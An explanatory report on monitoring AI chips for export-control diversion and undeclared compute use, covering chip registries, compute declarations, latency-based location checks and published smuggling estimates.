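# Automated detection of AI chips that report from the wrong place or use more compute than declared

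## What the monitoring looks for and why it is wanted

An AI chip is a processor that data centres use to train or run AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or B200. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at the same time. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China on national security grounds. To ship them to a restricted country, or to a customer with its headquarters in China, a company needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers US export controls. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), this requirement covered about 40 countries before BIS added five more in November 2026. Diversion means moving a chip to a place or user that its export authorisation does not allow.

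BIS looks for diversion mostly by sending staff to check on buyers, and it has few staff to do this. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counted about 1,000 such checks in 2021. It also identified a more basic problem, which was that BIS had no reliable way of knowing where chips were supposed to be. These problems explain the interest in software that does the initial screening. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends a cheap, continuous location check as the first line of detection, with video or on-site inspections where something looks wrong.

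### Two kinds of flag

A flag is an automatic notice that a reading does not match what an owner or operator declared beforehand. The monitor raises one kind of flag when a chip responds from a region where it should not be. This check requires a chip registry, a database that records each chip's identity, owner and authorised site. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS set one up.

Two recent discoveries show how investigators find chips without a registry. Lava, an Israeli security firm, found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips inside the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, because outsiders could reach the machines' monitoring software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Lava could not tell which building the chips were in. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice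 Huang* describes how Bloomberg reporters traced a rack of 72 restricted chips to a Shanghai data centre through a serial number in loan filings. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese firm that built the rack, declined to tell them who had first bought it. In both cases the hardware was plainly in the wrong country, but nobody outside the supply chain could say who had owned it, information that a registry would hold.

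*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that the authorities would also have reason to suspect evasion if a large number of tracked chips stopped reporting at once.

Monitoring raises the other kind of flag when chips do more work than someone declared for them. The record in this case is a compute declaration, in which an operator or customer states the chips, hours and purpose of a project. Compute is measured in GPU-hours or in FLOP. A GPU-hour is one AI chip either allocated or running for one hour. These two counts can differ. For example, a customer who rents a chip for a day and runs it for six hours has used 24 allocated GPU-hours and six running ones. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total FLOP of a job measures the work done. A chip that can perform 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, and achieves 40% of that in practice,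 does about 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP in one running GPU-hour.

The reasons for wanting this second flag are more varied, and some are still hypothetical. Avellar and Grunewald are thinking of a possible rule limiting how much compute foreign cloud companies may sell to certain customers, and of future international agreements on AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), written with a worldwide pause or cap on AI computing in mind, calls for checks that the declared use of chips matches their actual deployment. Avellar and Grunewald admit in a footnote that some of the most worrying uses, including weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of compute, in which case a monitor that looks for excess would miss them.

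Neither flag proves a violation. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for hardware that would itself act against a misplaced chip, describes today's location schemes as reporting only whether a chip is inside or outside the authorised region; enforcement is left to the exporter, the regulator or an inspector. Nvidia's monitoring software likewise collects each GPU's location and how busy it is but cannot disable the GPU, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*.

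### Passing one test and failing the other

The location flag concerns who holds the hardware, and the compute flag concerns how they use it. An operator that shipped a thousand chips to a forbidden country and ran them there for exactly the hours it had declared would not trigger the compute flag.

The reverse case is more common, or at least better documented, because a chip rented remotely never moves. Nscale, a British cloud company, gave a customer called Spring access to 2,304 B200 chips at its data centre in Glomfjord, Norway. Spring is a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* relays the Financial Times' judgement that the deal was legal under the rules at the time. A location check would have correctly placed the chips in Norway. But a lender, Macquarie, was concerned about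 how the chips were used, and required Nscale to monitor Spring and report "compute anomalies or suspicious configurations".

The same arrangement exists on a much larger scale in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of Johor's data-centre capacity, according to an S&P Global estimate cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). The estimate covers all capacity, not just restricted chips, but it gives some idea why the investor Stephen Wu, in The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*, described chips sitting in Johor "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". BIS targeted large rentals of this sort with a new rule in November 2026. Under the rule, chips already in place can need a new authorisation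 when their use changes, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Measuring compute does not solve the rental problem by itself, because it can show that a customer used more than it declared but not who the customer is. A barred company could rent through a front company that declares every hour it uses. The chips would be where they should be and the hours would match, so neither flag would go up. Avellar and Grunewald therefore treat checks on the end user as a separate category from checks on location and use.

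### How many chips go astray

*Diversion and resale* (April 2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the most detailed public estimate of diversion. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled to China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one. The median is roughly 3% of the world's AI compute and about a third of China's.

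Epoch AI estimated how many smuggled chips leave the legitimate supply chain and how many reach buyers in China. Every smuggled chip has to do both, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

Epoch AI's estimate of chips leaving starts from indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which allege that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, were diverted or disappeared. Two cases, one involving employees of the server maker Super Micro and the other involving the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of the capacity. Epoch AI lowers the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raises it to account for undiscovered schemes. The resulting estimate has a median of about 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

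Epoch AI estimates the number of chips arriving by multiplying the number of vendors in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells in a year. It estimates that there were 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, and that a typical vendor might sell about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adjusts for chips that bypass these vendors, which it puts at somewhat under a fifth. This method gives a median of about 700,000 chips and an even wider interval, 230,000 to 2.3 million.

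Epoch AI combines the two by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the first. It acknowledges in its notes on method that averaging two skewed distributions raises the median and narrows the interval. Some of the final range's apparent precision therefore comes from the averaging.

Most of the uncertainty on the diversion side comes from a number that nobody knows, namely the share of diverted compute that has ever come to light. Epoch AI calls this the detection rate. (It describes the past work of prosecutors and journalists, not the performance of a monitor.) A rough version of the calculation, using midpoints in place of the full simulation, shows how much hangs on it. Take the midpoint of Epoch AI's range for each of the two big cases, add the smaller ones, multiply by its 80% allowance for accurate reporting, and about 150,000 H100-equivalents of credible, known diversion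 remain. The total is then

total diverted = known diversion ÷ share that came to light

| Share that came to light | Implied total, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Those three rows nearly reproduce Epoch AI's median and interval for this side of the model. The 25% is Epoch AI's central guess, based partly on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It sets the rate higher than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat smuggler also exposes earlier shipments. This is reasoning by analogy, and Epoch AI gives the range as 10–80% in the main text but 10–60% in a footnote.

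Other estimates are similar. Researchers at CNAS estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS number and Epoch AI's resale model uses CNAS's ranges for vendors.

Nvidia disputes that the problem is large. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that diversion amounts to "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases", against "tens of millions of GPUs" in approved countries. If the first figure is a share of the second, half a percent of 20 million would still be 100,000 chips. The larger problem is that a count from court cases leaves out any diversion that prosecutors haven't found. Any tally of confirmed chips has a similar gap. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, documented 56 restricted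 chips bought by Chinese universities and institutes in about six months, plus 50 diverted shipments worth some $13.4 million, and said that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that US officials believe more than 115,000 chips have been smuggled. Epoch AI's median estimate is 466,000, counted in chips rather than H100-equivalents.

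Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed chip smuggling happens, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. None of these figures covers rented compute, which Epoch AI explicitly leaves out.

### One chip from registration to audit

Suppose an exporter sells a B200 to a data centre in Johor. At export, someone enters the chip's identity, its owner and the Johor site in the registry. The chip cannot answer messages until the data centre installs it and connects it to a network, so monitoring begins then. A customer rents it along with 999 others and declares a project: 1,000 chips for 30 days, or 720,000 allocated GPU-hours, to train a speech model. A trusted computer at a known place nearby sends the chip a message and times the reply, which puts a limit on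 how far away the chip can be. The cloud provider's logs record how many hours the customer's chips were allocated. The monitoring software compares the reply time with the registered site and the logged hours with the declaration. The replies are fast enough for Johor, but the logged hours total 1,080,000, 50% more than declared, so the software flags the project to an auditor, who asks for bills and allocation records. The customer may have extended the rental by 15 days without amending the declaration, or an undeclared second customer may have been using the chips. If the owner had instead shipped the server to Shanghai, the replies would have arrived too late for Johor, and the software would have flagged the chip's location.

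Parts of this monitoring already operate. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have* reports that Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they use them and to accept inspections. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The BIS registry and the routine audit of customers' compute are still proposals.

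## Recording what is expected: the chip registry and the compute declaration

The chip registry records where each chip should be, and the compute declaration records how much compute a customer has said it will use. Without them, a monitor could not tell that a chip replying from Shanghai belongs in Johor, or that 1,080,000 GPU-hours is more than the customer declared. Neither is a general requirement yet, although BIS has at times asked data centres for much of the same information.

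### What the registry records about each chip

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests recording each chip's unique identifier (such as a serial number), the company that bought it, the place or country where it is installed, and other relevant details. These fields are enough to detect a chip in the wrong country. The monitor needs a few more to tell a legal resale from a diversion, or a permitted customer from a barred one.

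| Field | What the monitor can test with it |
|---|---|
| Serial number | Whether the chip has an entry at all, and whether two sites claim the same chip |
| Attestation key | Whether the chip that answers is the one in the entry, not another with a copied label |
| Model | How much capacity the chip adds to a site's or a customer's total |
| Owner | Who must explain a flag, and whether a seller had the chip to sell |
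| Operator | Whose network and logs the readings should come from |
| Authorised site | Whether the reply times fit the place |
| Permitted users | Whether a customer in the allocation logs may use this chip |
| Dates | When the chip should start answering, and when its authorisation ends |

The first two fields identify the chip, but a serial number is easy to copy. Avellar and Grunewald describe the 2026 indictment of three men linked to Super Micro, who allegedly set up non-working replica servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers after shipping the real ones to China. An inspector who compared those stickers with a registry would have found nothing missing. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a quick screen and then requesting attestation from a powered-on chip, which is a proof of identity made with a secret key stored inside the chip. The registry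 would need only the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the proof but not to produce one.

A chip's model matters because US rules now set a limit based on capacity. Under BIS's November 2026 rule, suppliers need a licence for chips going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million total processing performance (TPP) to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. TPP is the US export-control measure of a chip's capacity, its peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the operation. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that the limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s. A list of 700 chips without their models would not show whether a customer was over the limit.

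The law also affects how precisely the site needs to be recorded. The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, and Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that the rule also covers transfers within each country. An entry that gave the site only as "Malaysia" would not reveal an unlicensed transfer from one Malaysian data centre to another.

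Separate fields for owner, operator and permitted users are necessary for rented chips. In the Glomfjord rental, a single field for whoever held the hardware would have listed Nscale but not Spring, the customer that used the chips.

### Keeping the record current

A sale opens a chip's entry and names the owner. Installation adds the operator, the site and the date from which the chip should answer messages. A resale changes the owner and often the operator, the site and the permitted users. Relocation changes the site, a repair may replace one chip with another, and retirement closes the entry. CNAS also proposes requiring owners to report lost or destroyed chips.

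BIS wrote rules for several of these events under its Data Center Validated End User (VEU) programme, which it created in 2024 so that approved data centres could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, a set of guidelines added in January 2025, required approved companies to report thefts and losses in transit within 30 days. They had to account twice a year for chips that had failed, moved or changed hands. Companies with a worldwide authorisation also had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries.

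If the registry is updated late, an owner who moved chips legally can look like a smuggler. Suppose the owner of the Johor chips moves them to Tokyo on 1 July, with every permission it needs, and informs the registry in its next half-yearly report. That report would be due on 15 January under the timetable in BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*. For those 198 days, the chips would respond too slowly for Johor, just as they would if they had been smuggled to Shanghai, and the software would flag them all.

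Repairs cause a smaller but steadier stream of errors. When technicians replace a dead chip, the old chip stops responding and the new one starts responding from a site where it has no registry entry. Each repair therefore creates two mismatches that last until someone updates the registry.

Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research computing centre in Illinois, where technicians replaced about 0.45% of the chips a year. That is roughly five chips, so one or two more failures would have changed the rate noticeably. In a fleet of 100,000 the same rate means 450 replacements a year, or about nine a week, and 900 changes to the registry. The number of mismatches at any moment depends on how long the updates take:

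mismatches at any moment = replacements per year × 2 × delay in days ÷ 365

| Delay before the registry changes | Mismatches among 100,000 chips, at 0.45% a year | At 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2 | 27 |
| 7 days | 17 | 190 |
| 30 days | 74 | 820 |
| Half-yearly reports, about 106 days on average | 260 | 2,900 |

The 5% column uses a guess that CNAS made in 2023, when it could find no public failure data for export-controlled chips in heavy use. CNAS started from the A100's specification, which implies a failure rate of 0.92% a year, and assumed that chips in a busy data centre fail about five times as often, as those in an older supercomputer had. The Illinois figure is a better guide to registry updates because it is based on actual replacements of the chips in question. But it comes from a single academic centre, and commercial training clusters may wear out their chips faster.

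Repairs are also a small part of the total. Assuming for illustration that chips are kept for five years, an operator with 100,000 chips retires 20,000 a year and installs as many new ones. Operators make these changes in large batches planned months ahead, so the owner can report them in advance.

With advance notice of a move, the registry can list both the old and the new site for, say, two weeks, and the monitor can accept silence or a reply from either. This also gives a smuggler two weeks in which nobody expects the chip to answer, so the period has to end with a reply from the new site. Retirement needs similar care, since an owner who has sold a chip to Shanghai could report it as scrap. The VEU guidelines asked for verifiable disposal procedures. The registry should also keep closed entries, because a reply from a chip reported as scrap is hard to explain innocently, whereas silence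 may just mean that a chip has broken.

### What a compute declaration contains

The VEU application is a partial precedent for a compute declaration. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), the rule that created the programme, asked applicants for a list of current and potential customers and a plan describing how much compute each kind of use would require. Avellar and Grunewald propose that customers above some size file an end-use declaration that gives their line of business, intended workloads and deployment regions, and acknowledges prohibited uses. An auditor can check those answers against company records, but software can compare a declaration with a usage log only if the declaration includes numbers.

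Here is what the customer in Johor might file for its speech model:

| Field | Entry | What the monitor can test |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Training a speech model | Whether the pattern of use fits the purpose |
| Customer | Legal name and account number | Whether the chips' permitted users include this customer |
| Chips reserved | 1,000 B200s | Whether the project occupied more chips than that |
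| GPU-hours | 720,000, allocated | Whether the logged total is higher |
| Expected utilisation | 40% | Whether the chips did more arithmetic per hour than expected |
| Start and end | 1 to 30 March | Whether work continued outside these dates |
| Margin for overruns | 10%, or 72,000 GPU-hours | How much excess the software should ignore |

Some of these fields can be checked against each other. A thousand chips can supply at most 720,000 allocated GPU-hours in 30 days, so a declaration that lists 900,000 for the same chips and dates is inconsistent, and the software can return it before the project starts. A declared total far below the maximum is also worth asking about, because the customer is reserving chips that it apparently does not plan to use.

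Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a job achieves, is used to convert GPU-hours into work. If a B200's peak is roughly 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, 720,000 GPU-hours at 40% utilisation come to about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, provided the chips run for the whole time. The declaration must also state whether its GPU-hours measure the time chips are running or the time they are allocated. If the customer declares running hours and the provider logs allocated hours, idle time will look like an overrun.

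Training runs crash and restart, so every project needs some margin above its declared hours. But a customer with 50 projects of this size and a 10% margin on each could use an extra 3.6 million GPU-hours without triggering a flag, which is enough for five more such projects. A margin on the customer's total can be much tighter, because overruns in some projects offset early finishes in others. If each project typically misses its declared hours by 10%, independently of the rest, the total typically misses by 10% ÷ √50, or about 1.4%. The real figure would be higher because projects are not fully independent (a network fault can delay many of them together), but the margin could still be well below 10%.

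### Declaring by chip, by project or by customer

A declaration for every chip would match the registry line by line. It suits hardware that an owner dedicates to one purpose for months. In a cloud, where the provider may assign a chip to several customers in a day, it would need constant changes, and replacing a failed chip would mean updating both the declaration and the registry.

Declaring by project fits the way people plan a training run, and it ties the hours to a purpose. But the customer decides what counts as a project and can present one very large run as ten modest ones. The provider's logs record which account had which chips, but not what the chips were used for.

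Declaring compute by customer matches how cloud providers bill. Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers add up each customer's jobs, compare the sum with the hours billed, and report the result to BIS or an auditor twice a year. The sum includes all of a run even if the customer splits it into several projects, but a large customer's total can hide an undeclared project. A customer can also divide its work among several providers, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

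The TPP limit applies to a customer's capacity, not to its hours, so the declaration must include both. At about 16,000 TPP per H100, the figure that TechCrunch's calculation implies, a Chinese company that rents 1,500 H100s for a week has 24 million TPP, twice the limit, but uses only 252,000 allocated GPU-hours. If it rented 500 for a year, it would stay within the limit at 8 million TPP but use 4.4 million allocated GPU-hours.

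It is probably most practical for customers to declare each project and for the software to also total the projects for each customer. Separate declarations for each chip would add little, since the registry already lists who may use it.

### Records that could seed a registry

Exporters already file details of each shipment electronically before it leaves, and BIS can consult these filings. Together with licence applications, the filings give quantities and end users. Avellar and Grunewald point out that these records are a running total of past shipments and do not show what is in a building today. If a buyer received 5,000 chips, sold 2,000 and scrapped 100, the records still list it with 5,000. General US record-keeping rules do not require the inventory logs that would reveal the difference.

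A registry filled from sales records would also start with many chips listed in the wrong country. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue, but only about 1% of the chips are in use there, according to 2025 statistics in Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, said that most chips sold through the country go straight to their final destinations without entering it.

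The VEU reports came much closer to what a monitor needs. Every six months, an approved data centre had to give BIS its current inventory, the dates chips arrived and who received them, an account of how it was using its compute, and a list of its customers with a description of each one's use. Under the 2025 guidelines, the reports had to include the quantity and type of chips at each facility but not their serial numbers, so BIS could have learned that a site was 200 chips short, but not which chips were missing. The reports covered only companies that had applied to the programme and passed its review.

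According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS abolished the programme in November 2026 through the same rule that rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden-era regulation under which it had issued the 2025 guidelines. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so the guidelines are better evidence of what the agency was prepared to ask for than of the records it holds. Shortly before the change, Avellar and Grunewald suggested extending the VEU inventory duty to other chip owners, but BIS would now have to write that duty from scratch.

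The November rule creates some new records in exchange. Companies headquartered in the United States can receive chips in the five newly listed countries without a licence but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Monthly reports would suit a registry far better than half-yearly ones, though they come from the companies that BIS evidently worries about least. According to The National Law Review, BIS also expects exporters to keep records of the checks that foreign data centres make on their customers. Those records could help fill the permitted-users field.

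Other governments may hold useful records. Wong said that Singapore tracks how the chips in its own data centres are deployed. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

### Proposals for a central registry

CNAS proposed in 2023 that BIS collect the data through a licence that it would normally approve, on condition that the exporter report on the chips afterwards. BIS already had a similar reporting duty for certain high-performance computers. CNAS estimated that a pilot, including some inspections by existing staff, might cost less than $1 million. It also said BIS might exempt purchases of eight chips or fewer while these remain a small part of the market. The exemption would spare small buyers paperwork, but a smuggler could use it to acquire 800 chips in a hundred orders.

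IAPS is interested in a registry mainly because it would strengthen location checks. Regulators can try to establish without a registry that a chip is outside the restricted countries, but a registry would give them a specific site to check the chip against. A smuggler would then have to imitate the reply times of that site, which IAPS thinks would probably be impractical at scale for most groups other than governments. Mobile networks run a simpler system. Every phone transmits a unique number when it joins a network, and the network refuses it if the number is on a list of stolen phones. A chip registry would instead have to list every legitimate chip and its current address.

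Avellar and Grunewald think BIS could also use a registry to find inconsistencies between companies' reports. They would like the registry to include re-exports from third countries, but concede that some foreign governments and re-exporters may not cooperate.

Resales are hard to track because of how chips reach their users. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers such as Dell and Super Micro or through a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. Under US law, Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what a reseller does with the chips unless they knew the reseller planned to divert them, so they have limited reason to follow a chip beyond the first sale. The law also applies to foreign resellers, but checking their records may require help from their governments.

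The November rule helps in the five listed countries, where a resale now generally needs a licence and so should leave a record. CNAS suggested going further, with contracts that require buyers to get the appropriate licence before reselling chips. The last recorded owner could also remain responsible for a chip in the registry until the new owner confirms the transfer, which would give sellers a reason to report promptly.

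A registry that relied on new export licences would not include chips already sold. CNAS estimated in 2023 that about a million controlled chips had been exported, and it planned for a time when there would be ten million. BIS could ask owners to enrol their older chips, but the holders of smuggled ones would not come forward.

Starting from the manufacturers' production lists might work better. Every chip ever made would get an entry that stayed open until an owner claimed the chip, and auditors could then count the unclaimed chips. This would also cover chips that smugglers buy inside the United States and take abroad without filing anything. It would work only if manufacturers have kept each chip's serial number and key and are willing to share them. Even then, an unclaimed entry would be weak evidence of smuggling, since many legitimate owners of a four-year-old H100 may never hear of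 the registry or may not bother to reply.

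## Checking where a chip is

Once the registry lists an authorised site for a chip, the monitor has to check from a distance that the chip is there. Most proposals use landmark servers, which are trusted computers at known places that measure how long the chip takes to reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is near the server.

### Turning a delay into a distance

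The answer has to come from the right chip, which is why the check includes attestation. A single measurement works like this:

1. The server that houses the chip opens an encrypted connection to the landmark.
2. The landmark sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before, and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key.
4. The server sends the signed number back, and the landmark stops the clock.
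5. The landmark checks the signature against the public key in the registry and discards the measurement if the two do not match.

Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance and send it early.

A GPU cannot run this exchange alone. According to a technical brief from IAPS, the server's main processor has to handle it and pass on the chip's signed messages, which the processor cannot create itself. Intel's documentation describes a similar arrangement for the attestation that Nvidia GPUs already support, in which driver software on the GPU's server supplies the evidence. Owners also have to adjust their firewalls, which normally block such messages. The method therefore depends on some cooperation from the owner.

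From the measured time, the landmark calculates how far away the chip could be:

maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 km in a vacuum. Since the signal has to travel both ways, each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 km of distance in fibre, or 150 km in a vacuum. Ordinary internet traffic stays within the fibre limit. A radio or laser link could exceed that limit, but no signal can exceed the vacuum limit.

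Suppose a chip declared in Johor answers a landmark in Singapore in 2 ms. The chip must be within 200 km of the landmark if the signal travelled at the speed of light in fibre, and within 300 km even if it travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. The chip cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, because an answer from there would take at least 26 ms by fibre and at least 17 ms by any means.

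If the answer takes 40 ms, the speed of light in fibre means the chip could be anywhere within 4,000 km of Singapore, an area that includes both Johor and Shenzhen. Someone may have moved the chip, but its traffic may also be taking a detour, or its owner may be delaying its answers. Delay measurements can therefore prove that a chip is near, but not that it is far away.

Long delays often have innocent causes. IAPS gives the example of a message from Moscow to New York that passes through Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 km to reach a city 7,500 km away. It also found that messages between Seoul and Shanghai took about as long as those between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far. *VerLoc* (Kohls and Diaz, 2021), which describes a system for locating ordinary servers, reports that signals cross the internet at 22% to 67% of the speed of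 light. An honest chip 300 km from a landmark would therefore need 3 ms to answer at the fastest speed and 9 ms at the slowest.

Congestion and detours can only add time, so the landmark repeats the measurement and keeps the fastest answer. The IAPS brief suggests about 20 repetitions, and Kohls and Diaz used 200.

The time the chip spends signing also raises the distance limit, by 500 km under the fibre cap if signing takes 5 ms. The landmark could safely subtract those 5 ms only if the chip cannot sign any faster. An owner who found a way to sign in 1 ms would gain 4 ms, enough to hide another 400 km of distance.

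The choice of speed cap can decide whether a chip passes the check. IAPS gives an example, based on real timing data, of a chip in Tokyo whose nearest landmark is in Osaka. The average one-way time is 4.665 ms. With the fibre cap, the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out Shanghai, about 1,370 km away. With the vacuum cap, the limit is 1,400 km, which doesn't rule out Shanghai. After a moderate amount of experimenting with other timing data, IAPS expects that the vacuum cap could fail to clear honest chips more than half the time. Closer landmarks would reduce the problem. For example, a landmark in Tokyo might receive an answer in 1 ms, which would rule out Shanghai with either cap.

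### A rule with three results

Each timed answer places the chip within a circle around one landmark, and answers from several landmarks place it in the area where their circles overlap. The software can then compare that area with the registered site and with the places where the chip is not allowed.

| Result | Could the chip be at its registered site? | Could it be somewhere forbidden? | What the monitor does |
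|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Yes | No | Waits for the next scheduled check |
| Elsewhere | No | Possibly | Flags the chip, unless the registry lists a move |
| Unresolved | Yes | Yes | Repeats the check and tries nearer landmarks, then flags the chip if nothing changes |

If the only forbidden area is China, the 2 ms answer from Johor is consistent and the 40 ms answer is unresolved. The monitor can change "unresolved" to "elsewhere" only if the chip quickly answers another landmark. Suppose it answers one in Taipei in 15 ms. Even if the signals travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip must be within 2,250 km of Taipei. Johor is about 3,200 km from Taipei, so the chip is not in Johor, although it could be in China, Taiwan, Japan or the Philippines.

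A diverted chip may never produce such clear evidence. In IAPS's example, when a Japanese company resells the Tokyo chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the one-way time to Osaka rises to 24.24 ms, which raises the chip's maximum possible distance from Osaka to 4,848 km. A circle of that radius includes both Tokyo and Shanghai. The monitor should still flag a chip that used to answer quickly and now never does, but an auditor should know that the flag is not evidence of where the chip went.

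The IAPS brief recommends comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the suspicious pattern persists. Waiting has little downside because a smuggled chip will still be in the wrong country two days later, and by then many network problems will have cleared up.

### Borders, detours and authorised moves

The closer a forbidden place is to the landmark, the faster the chip has to respond to rule that place out. The table shows the slowest response that would rule it out for three pairs of places. The first two pairs are IAPS's examples of difficult borders, and the third is Singapore and Hainan, the nearest Chinese province.

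| Landmark | Place to rule out | Approximate distance | Slowest useful answer, fibre cap | Slowest useful answer, vacuum cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gdańsk, Poland | Kaliningrad, Russia | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |
| Seoul, South Korea | Qingdao, China | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
| Singapore | Hainan, China | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |

A data centre in Gdańsk could meet the limit only with a landmark very close by and a chip that signs almost instantly. A data centre in Singapore would have far more leeway on both, as long as the forbidden area is China.

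The Johor chip is harder to check if the forbidden area is everywhere outside Malaysia. Singapore and the Indonesian island of Batam are also within 300 km of the landmark, so the same 2 ms reply leaves the check unresolved. This matters because BIS's November 2026 rule covers all three countries. Johor's main city is about 25 km from central Singapore, which makes a difference of a quarter of a millisecond on the fibre cap. Small variations in network equipment or signing time could easily hide that difference. Timing probably cannot show whether a chip is in Johor or Singapore, though it can show that the chip has not gone to China.

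Landmarks therefore need to be much denser in some regions than in others. IAPS thinks several would be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, which are mostly far from restricted countries. It would put one in each major city or subregion of East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia.

Detours in internet routing can make a whole site look as if it has moved. The IAPS brief warns that internet providers in less developed regions may send domestic traffic through another country. It suggests choosing landmarks that connect directly to chip owners' internet providers. The monitor can also trace the messages' route or ask the provider about it.

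A gap in a chip's responses can help distinguish a move from a network change, because nobody can ship a server to another country while it is running. If a chip's response time rises from 2 ms to 9 ms from one minute to the next, its traffic has probably taken a new route. If the chip stops responding for three days and comes back at 9 ms, it may have been moved. The monitor has to check often enough to tell these cases apart, and once a week is too seldom.

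After an authorised move, the result is "elsewhere" for the old site and "consistent" for the new one. If the owner has not reported the move, the monitor raises a flag, and a quick answer from the chip to a landmark near the new site gives the auditor a good idea of where to look.

Some secure data centres have no internet connection, so timing cannot work there. According to *The Chip Security Act*, a page from CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the US bill of that name, the bill would let such sites instead use on-site audits, inventories, or certificates from a US-headquartered company that keeps secure control of the chips. The registry would need to mark these sites as offline and record the date of the last count. Otherwise, every check would flag them for not responding.

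### Chips that stop answering

If a chip doesn't respond, the monitor has no delay to measure. The chip may have failed, technicians may have switched it off, or someone may be shipping it to China. Checking what the other chips at the site are doing helps narrow down the cause.

At the replacement rates from Illinois and CNAS, technicians at a site with 1,000 chips would replace roughly 5 to 50 a year, so an occasional silent chip is normal. If 200 chips stop answering in the same hour, there must be a common cause, because it isn't believable that so many would break down separately at once.

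| What the monitor observes | Most likely explanation | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| One chip in a server goes silent while the others answer | A breakdown | A repair record and a replacement chip |
| Every chip goes silent, then returns within hours with the same delays | A power or network failure | Other machines at the site failing at the same time |
| Every chip slows down at once without going silent | A new network route | A trace of the route |
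| 200 chips go silent for good while 800 answer normally | Retirement, a sale or a diversion | The owner's records, then a video check or a visit |
| Those 200 chips return after a week with different delays | A move | Quick answers to landmarks elsewhere |

A site-wide failure often has a harmless cause, since one broken cable can disconnect every chip. The pattern in the fourth row is more worrying. Because 800 chips still respond, the building must have power and a working connection, so somebody has done something to the other 200. If those 200 fill complete servers or racks, removal becomes more likely, because breakdowns do not usually follow equipment boundaries.

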